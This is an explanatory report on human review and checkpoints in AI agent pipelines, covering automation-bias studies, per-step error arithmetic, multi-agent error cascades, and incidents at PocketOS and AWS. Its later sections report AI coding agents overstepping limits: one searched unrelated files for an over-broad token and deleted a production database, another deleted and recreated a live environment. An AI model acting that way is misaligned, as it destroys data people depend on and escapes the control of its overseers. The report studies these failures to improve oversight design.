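The paid testers may have done badly because they had little stake or expertise in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this some support. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and given them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, where domain experts did their own kind of work.

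*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice would be higher than 7%. Still, these experts held on to their own judgement far more than the testers did, and one likely reason is that they had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

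The evidence on software developers doing their own work is less reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company could therefore be badly wrong if it judges its approval step by how thoroughly its engineers review code.

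Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure somebody, also reported approving things unread more often than others did. These are self-reports, and a survey can't establish causation, but the results suggest that a warning or an hour of training won't do much to improve an approval step that people already click through.

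Dissanayake and colleagues directly observed 36 programmers as each worked through six small tasks, and recorded where each check broke down. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic tests but violated one of the written requirements. The programmers knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

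Reviewers did at least one check beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. In five cases they had this evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A reviewer needs time and knowledge of the job to think of that test. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects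 and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The programmers fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of the hardest kind, so the 39% average depends on which defects the researchers chose. Applying that figure, or Anthropic's 13.6%, to another pipeline would be a mistake.

### Pay and feedback

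Money might help if reviewers miss errors through inattention. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested this in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the experiment described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

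Participants rejected 42% of wrong advice, up from 20%, when researchers paid a 20-cent bonus and immediately told them whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still didn't reject more than half of the wrong advice. The same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, so it's impossible to tell which caused the improvement.

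Other results suggest that money wasn't the main reason reviewers missed errors. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect on the 2,784 people in Beck and colleagues' experiment. In another experiment, reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the AI was usually wrong. Incentives raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% for people without AI. In the coding experiment, the programmers saw after three tasks how their solutions had performed, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They may also have improved through practice.

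Researchers can easily give immediate feedback in an experiment because they know the answers, but a refund clerk may learn of a mistake weeks later or never. A retailer can do the same by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong to her queue and telling her right away whether she caught them. This would also let the retailer estimate the share of errors she catches, to within about 10 percentage points with 100 planted cases.

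### Plans, prompts and interruptions

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, but only 3% of single permission prompts. The same people are using the same agent in both cases, so a general unwillingness to object can't explain the low rate for permission prompts.

Neither number measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and a reviewer who approved only 97% would look overcautious. A user may also reject a plan that contains no error because she has changed her mind or prefers another approach. But the difference between the numbers shows that people engage with plans. A plan comes up once or a few times in a task, states what the agent intends in terms the user understands, and appears before anyone has put work into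 the result. Permission prompts may come up forty times in an afternoon, and each may be a single line of shell code.

Experienced users seem to shift their attention in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

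Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from in the loop to on the loop. Part of the rise in interruptions is probably because users who approve every command can refuse the ones they dislike, so they have less need to interrupt. The users with hundreds of sessions are also the ones who stayed with the product, and they may have differed from the others at the start.

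More interruptions don't necessarily mean more caught errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. It also reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The study doesn't count the harmful actions that finished before anyone noticed. If an action takes a second and can't be undone, a person watching the agent, however attentive, is no substitute for approval beforehand.

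People who supervised web agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* improved the results, mainly by stopping the task when the agent strayed from what they expected. Early checks can also save time, because an error found earlier leaves less to redo. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took 13.5% less time than confirming only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it.

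### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

A reviewer can do harm by overruling correct output. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

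Those experiments used older systems, and most approval steps are narrower than the collaborations they tested. A clerk who can only accept or block a refund can't replace a correct amount with a wrong one, though she can still block a valid payment. The pattern still matters for a company whose agent is improving. Her corrections are mostly improvements while the agent makes more mistakes than she does, but once it makes fewer, she helps only where she has information the agent lacks, such as news that the courier lost a van of parcels. A reviewer with the same summary and rules as the agent may have nothing to add.

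### What makes a checkpoint real

A human reviewer can stop errors when she gets few enough requests to consider each one carefully, has the information she needs, has time to think, and can refuse. Removing a reviewer who meets none of these conditions lets very few extra errors through, even if the company has a record of her approving every step. The loss can be serious if she is an expert who meets all four. Anthropic still advises its customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

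Reviewers need enough context to test the agent's claim. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without reading them. Similarly, a clerk reviewing a refund needs the original complaint and the customer's claim history, rather than the agent's two-line summary. It probably also helps if she decides on an amount before seeing the agent's, as the medical experts did. She must know the work well enough to use this information, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that long reliance on automation erodes that knowledge.

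A clerk who has a button for refusing will still use it less if refusing means extra paperwork, a missed target or an argument with the sales department, as the participants did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If the clerk can't realistically refuse, their role is mostly to take the blame for errors.

For the retailer, these conditions favour reviewing fewer cases. Suppose it gives the 50 most doubtful refunds of the day to one clerk, who has more than nine minutes for each. Her eight hours cost 240 dollars. If those 50 cases contain 15 of the 20 errors and she catches 60% of them, she stops nine and prevents 720 dollars of losses. Reviewers who read all 1,000 cases and caught 39% of the errors, as in the coding experiment, would stop about eight, at a cost of 1,500 dollars. The saving depends on how the 50 cases are selected. If they were a random sample, they would contain one error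 on average, and the clerk would prevent about 48 dollars of losses a day.

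## How errors spread from step to step

The arithmetic so far has treated each refund as a single decision that is either right or wrong, but the pipeline reaches that decision in steps. It reads the complaint, finds the order and then sets the amount. If it misreads the complaint, it may look up the wrong order and calculate a refund for a parcel the customer never mentioned. When later steps build on an earlier mistake like this, it is called error propagation. A clerk who checks the work between steps can stop a mistake early. Without that check, the damage depends on how many steps follow, how reliable they are, and whether they correct the mistake or make it worse.

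### Success over many steps

Suppose that each step comes out right with probability p, that the steps go wrong independently of one another, and that a single mistake ruins the run. The chance that a run of n steps succeeds is then

P = pⁿ

Three steps lead up to the refund decision. If they are equally reliable, a combined error rate of 2% means that each is right about 99.3% of the time. Longer runs are much harder to complete without a mistake. A coding agent that takes 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time does so in only 37% of its runs.

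The formula also gives the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until it falls to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete runs about ten times longer with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of run a model can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. They relate this to METR's finding that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half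 the time was doubling every seven months.

OpenAI's internal figures are consistent with this pattern. They show its agents' success rate on research tasks rising from 23% to 46%. If the formula held and the tasks stayed equally hard, the agents' error rate per step fell by about 47%, which nearly doubles the length of task they can complete at a given success rate.

A 50% success rate is a poor standard for unattended work, however. A company that needs 90% of its runs to succeed has to keep them to less than a sixth of the length at which half succeed.

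### Where the model goes wrong

The formula assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out its instructions incorrectly.

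All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that answered without writing out its reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy must have dropped along the way, because it started well above the constant accuracy of about 95% per turn that would produce that result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record had no errors, smaller models were less accurate than at the start because the record was long. Very large models handled the length. But wrong answers in the record made models of every size less accurate, and more wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language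 models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely avoided the effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether every earlier answer was right or every one was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers instead of likely text. Another is that the software discards their earlier reasoning, so it can't affect later turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

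Leading agents now generally use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for the non-reasoning models of 2025. Reasoning may help less when the mistake is saved in a file. If an agent writes the wrong order number into a customer's record and reads it back an hour later, the number looks no different from a correct one.

Self-conditioning makes failed runs worse but doesn't change the share of flawless runs, because it starts only after the first mistake. In an invented example, an agent errs on 1% of steps while its record is clean and on 10% after it has made a mistake. Over 100 steps, 37% of its runs are still flawless, but self-conditioning raises the average number of mistakes per run from 1 to 4.3. A company that put this agent's average accuracy per step, 95.7%, into the formula would get a success rate of about 1%, when the true rate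 is 37%.

The formula fails here because it multiplies average success rates, which don't show whether mistakes occur together. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. Multiplying gives a success rate of one quarter, but the true rate is one half if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

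The possible range is much wider for a long run. With 100 steps at 99% each, the run succeeds 99% of the time if all the steps fail on the same cases, and never if each step fails on a different 1% of cases. The formula's 37% is right only if the failures are unrelated. In the refund pipeline, a garbled complaint might cause an error at every step that handles it. More cases would then finish without errors than the formula predicts, and the errors would be concentrated in a few cases.

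In real runs of up to 50 steps by four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Agents were overconfident late in a run, but averaging all stages together hid this. An agent's stated confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of when its own run has gone wrong.

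An agent does better when it can correct its own mistakes. If a lookup fails because the agent mistyped an order number, the tool returns an error message and the agent can try again. An agent that is right on 99% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes is as likely to complete a task correctly as one that is right on 99.5%. But the agent needs a visible sign of failure to make these repairs, and a refund to the wrong customer produces the same confirmation as a refund to the right one.

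### Adding checkpoints

A checkpoint enters the model in the same way as self-correction. If it catches and corrects a share k of the mistakes, each step ends up wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − k), and the chance of success becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − k)]ⁿ

With p at 99%, checking every step gives these results:

| Share of mistakes caught and corrected | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
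| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 13.6% | 42% | 80 |
| 89% | 90% | 630 |

The two catch rates are those of the paid testers and the automated gate in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. They are only illustrative here, because blocking a command is easier than correcting a mistake, and many mistakes are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The calculation also assumes that the check's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, which is doubtful when both come from similar models.

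The weak check adds five percentage points and interrupts the run 100 times. At three minutes each, those interruptions take someone five hours. The strong check makes the run about nine times longer, but its false alarms also add up. If false alarms were independent, the gate's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks would interrupt a third of harmless 100-step runs at least once.

In this model, the placement of checks doesn't affect the success rate. A single check at the end with the same 89% chance of finding and correcting each mistake would also raise the success rate to 90%, with one interruption instead of 100. The case for checking early therefore depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as the rework saved and the possibility that mistakes get harder to find as they move down the pipeline.

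### How an error changes form

Suppose a parcel arrived on 30 May, the customer complained on 3 June, and the agent reads the delivery date as 3 May. At this point, anyone with the courier's record can see the mistake. The next step calculates that the complaint came 31 days after delivery, one day past the retailer's limit. The final step writes a polite letter rejecting the claim as too late. The letter follows the rules and matches the decision, and it may not mention the delivery date, so a clerk who reads only the letter has no reason to object.

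*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied how errors spread through a pipeline of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the report, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text. In the paper's example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% increase from that figure, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble, and the fourth, which has no access to the filings, approves the report.

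Researchers planted 346 false numbers in the first agent's output across 140 questions, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%. After each stage, they asked another model, GPT-4o, to look for suspicious claims without giving it the right answers. It detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with the right answers detected 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Both detection rates dropped most at the first handover, where plain figures turned into calculations.

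A better model helps only up to a point. Of the models that Singh and Pawar tried on the first agent's text, the best detected 87.0% of the errors. False percentages were generally easier to detect than false dollar amounts. This is because a company's stated costs can be 13% too high and still look reasonable, so someone has to check them against the filing.

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline with no check, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each handover. The checks were programs that compared each number with known correct values.

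| | No check | Final check | Check at each handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors surviving in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checking at each handover clearly worked, but timing does not explain the whole gap between 58.4% and 16.2%. The early checks led to corrections, while the final check could only flag errors because no agent came after it to fix them. It could therefore hardly have reduced the number of surviving errors, and the 2.3-point difference between the final check and no check is probably due to chance. A final check that sent the report back for repair would presumably have done better.

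The check at the last handover flagged only 10.7% of the planted errors, but only 24.6% were still in the text by then, so it flagged roughly two-fifths of what it could have found. The 10.7% figure is therefore weak support for Singh and Pawar's further conclusion that nearly nine in ten errors are past recovery by that point. The steady fall in GPT-4o's detection rate is better evidence that errors become harder to see, because only the agents' own rewriting was removing errors in that part of the study.

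The handover checks also caught many errors that the next agent did not correct. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and passed a correction along with the text, but 70.2% of the errors were still in the next agent's output. The second and third checks together found only about five errors that the first had missed. They mostly flagged the same errors again, which seems to have helped, because the share of errors that survived kept falling. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the false number disappeared but no correct one replaced it, which left a gap in the report.

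These gaps probably explain part of the lower quality score. The scoring model judged whether a report was consistent but had no access to the facts, so a fluent report built on a false number could score higher than a correct one with a gap. The score is also noisy. Reports that went through the final check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the check changed nothing in them.

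All the agents in this study used small models that were already old in 2026, and newer ones may follow corrections more reliably. Numbers in a financial report are also unusually easy to check. A program can compare two amounts more easily than it can compare a customer's account of a broken vase with a summary of that account. A live pipeline rarely has a list of right answers. The retailer's nearest equivalent is the original record, such as the courier's delivery date, which a program could compare with the agent's version before the next step uses it.

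### An agent that checks the others

A company can also have another agent do the checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In the "independent" design, several agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In the "centralised" design, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results.

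The study's error amplification factors were 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent at 1. They are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and even a team that failed every time would have failed less than twice as often.

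The relevant measure for wrong results is the task-level ratio, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 1.18 for independent teams, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and almost exactly 1 for centralised teams, which failed on 53.7%. The coordinator seems to have prevented the extra failures that came from splitting up the work, but on average centralised teams did no better than a single agent and needed nearly four times as many turns.

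Another reason the larger factors are weak evidence about results is that the trace-level factor did not significantly predict how well teams performed once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. On a Minecraft planning task, where each move depends on the one before, centralised teams scored 50% lower than single agents and independent teams scored 70% lower. Most office pipelines like the refund one are closer to the planning task, because the agent must find the order before it can decide the amount. Adding a coordinator to such a pipeline could take effort away from the steps themselves.

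### Agents that weaken or correct errors

Later steps can correct or weaken earlier mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, with each later agent improving on the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the claims they tracked were corrected and 19.4% were weakened, while 21.3% remained errors and 7.3% got worse.

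The agents here had a different job from those in Singh and Pawar's study, which found what looks like the opposite. Each agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could work out its own answer from general knowledge. Singh and Pawar's writer agent received only the analyst's text and had no other source for Boeing's costs. A later step can correct an earlier one if it has access to the same evidence, which a human reviewer also needs.

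Part of the improvement may have come from the models. The averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the longer chains. LLaMA may have made fewer unsupported claims in any position. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 because the later agents sometimes deleted or "corrected" true claims. For a retailer, an extra agent that tidies up complaints could remove decisive true details as well as false ones.

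An error does more damage when it reaches agents through their shared input than when only one agent receives it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of agent team that answered questions requiring facts from several documents. When one agent received the error, the teams' accuracy fell by about two to four percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, it fell by 16 to 27 points. The other agents could outvote, ignore or correct a single agent that had the false fact, but when the error was in the shared input, no agent had the true fact.

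The drop in accuracy also depended on how the team was organized. With one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% under the shared error when all the agents exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% when the team worked in rounds of feedback. The largest model had the highest accuracy without errors but still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents got the same false information, so using a stronger model did not guarantee resistance. All three models were from the Qwen family and were tested on answering questions rather than taking actions, so the exact losses may not carry over to other pipelines.

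Because agents can amplify, weaken or correct what they receive, the step with the worst output may not be where the error began. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the outputs. They found the right agent 43% of the time by picking the one whose output had changed most, and 77% of the time with a method that first estimated how much of each agent's change was inherited from earlier agents. Similarly, if an engineer responds to a bad refund letter by rewriting the instructions of the agent that wrote it, the misread delivery date will keep causing bad decisions.

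### The same mistake many times over

Companies often run many copies of an agent at once, with the same model and usually the same instructions, and these copies can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, asked to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a program that simulates light rays or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

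The same behaviour that causes a minor problem like a duplicate name can also overwhelm a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The tactic might have worked if only one agent had used it.

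Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same company's models, though it still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. This variety is less reassuring within a single firm, where every copy of the refund agent may have the same model, instructions and rules.

Shared mistakes limit what a company can gain by running an agent several times and taking a majority vote. If three copies are each wrong on 2% of refunds and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.12%. If they are all wrong on the same refunds, the majority is wrong on 2%, the same as a single run, even though the company has paid for three.

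Shared mistakes can also concentrate losses. The retailer's 2% error rate could mean about 20 wrong refunds every day, costing 1,600 dollars. It could also mean 49 days without a mistake and one day when the courier changes the format of its delivery dates and the agent gets all 1,000 cases wrong. The average is the same, but the second pattern costs 80,000 dollars in a day. Several clerks would probably not all misread the new format the same way, and one might ask a colleague why every parcel seemed to be late.

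## Stopping, undoing and taking over when a pipeline goes wrong

On the day the courier changes its date format, the retailer loses the full 80,000 dollars only if the pipeline runs until closing time. If somebody notices at ten in the morning and halts it, the loss is much smaller. The harm depends on how fast the damage accrues, how long it takes someone to notice, how long the run then takes to stop, and how much of the damage people can undo. When damage accrues at a steady rate, the loss is

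L = d(t + s)(1 − u)

Here d is the damage per hour, t the hours until someone notices, s the hours from then until the run stops, and u the share of the damage that people undo. The faulty pipeline makes 125 wrong payments an hour at 80 dollars each, so d is 10,000 dollars.

| What goes wrong | Loss if nothing comes back | Loss if half comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong payment | $80 | $40 |
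| A wrong rule, noticed after 30 minutes and stopped 5 minutes later | $5,833 | $2,917 |
| A wrong rule that runs for eight hours | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| A wrong rule that runs for seven working days | $560,000 | $280,000 |

Removing the clerk mostly lengthens t, which even an inattentive reviewer can shorten. Suppose a clerk has only a 13.6% chance of objecting to any one wrong refund, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. She would miss most scattered mistakes. But when every case is wrong, the chance that she approves all 20 cases in her first hour is 0.864²⁰, or about 5%. She may therefore still expose a fault that affects every case, as long as her objection reaches someone who can halt the run. The estimate assumes that her misses are independent, but if the wrong date looks right to her once, it may look right in all 20 cases.

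Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a fault with a far higher d, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 old code on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Once staff knew something was wrong, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too.

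### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Stopping a run cannot limit the damage when a single action does all of it. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database to a single action by an AI agent on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had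 created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account.

The agent then sent Railway one command, volumeDelete. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, it took nine seconds. The volume held the production data (the live records customers depend on) and its recent backups. The newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

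On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies piece the bookings together from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data was recovered, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Some press accounts are out of date, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), which described the missing months as a permanent loss. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and the work of rebuilding records by hand. The formula leaves out this kind of harm, which grows until somebody restores the service,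 even if the fault itself was brief.

### What the two companies dispute

Crane and Railway agree on the command, and both published it. They disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and says customers can limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. So narrower tokens existed, but Crane may still be right that customers couldn't limit them by operation. The three kinds limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab mentions finer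 permissions only for a separate login method meant for outside apps.

Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. The recovery supports his account, but Crane couldn't see or use those copies, and on the Saturday he had to plan as if they didn't exist.

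Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken. This is the most widely quoted part of the story but also the weakest evidence, because a language model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one, whatever led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat such details with caution. One detail in the agent's answer is still useful. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, so deleting a disk at a hosting company violated the spirit of the rule but not its wording.

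### Where a person could have stepped in

The first chance to prevent the incident came when Crane created the token. He says he would never have stored it had he known what it could do. Later, the agent could have asked for help when it hit the credential mismatch. A person watching the session might also have wondered why the agent was searching unrelated files for a token.

Crane does not say whether Cursor's settings required approval for commands like the one that deleted the volume. If they did not, a prompt before it ran would have been the last chance to prevent the deletion. The reviewer would have seen one line containing the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that the volume held live data. An attentive developer could still have refused, because fixing a login in a test environment shouldn't require deleting a disk, but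 one who had already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon might well have approved it.

Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds, but Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs. Had that delay been in place in April, Crane's response would have been more than fast enough, even with no reviewer, a careless agent and a token with too many permissions.

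A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, but one limited to a single environment might not have. A token confined to staging would probably have prevented it, unless staging and production shared the volume, a possibility the agent raised in its later explanation. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its services. If those services were live, a token limited to production would have met that need and might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

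The missing delay was dangerous for people too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer reports using the same command on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, to remove one of two conflicting volumes. The customer picked the wrong one and lost the production data. Requiring human approval would have added little protection, since a person had apparently chosen the volume.

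An undo mechanism also covers only the kinds of damage its designers had in mind. Another Railway customer accidentally deleted the tables inside a database and asked for the help PocketOS had received. According to a reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the cases differ because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that. Deleting the tables leaves the volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes is not triggered.

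### Amazon's access settings

Much the same argument about permissions followed an interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system customers use. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

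An unnamed senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times of two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", in which engineers let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* calls the company's response unusually pointed. Amazon acknowledged an interruption in one of its 39 regions to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, but called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. It blamed the interruption on a user error in setting access controls, which it said could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer involved had been using a role with broader permissions than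 expected.

The two explanations of the December event are compatible. The agent needed the broad role to delete the environment, but somebody or something still had to choose deletion as the fix. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but we can't infer from that how often a person would. An engineer who knows that customers are using a service has an obvious reason to look for a less destructive fix, although people also make destructive mistakes, as when the Railway customer deleted the wrong volume.

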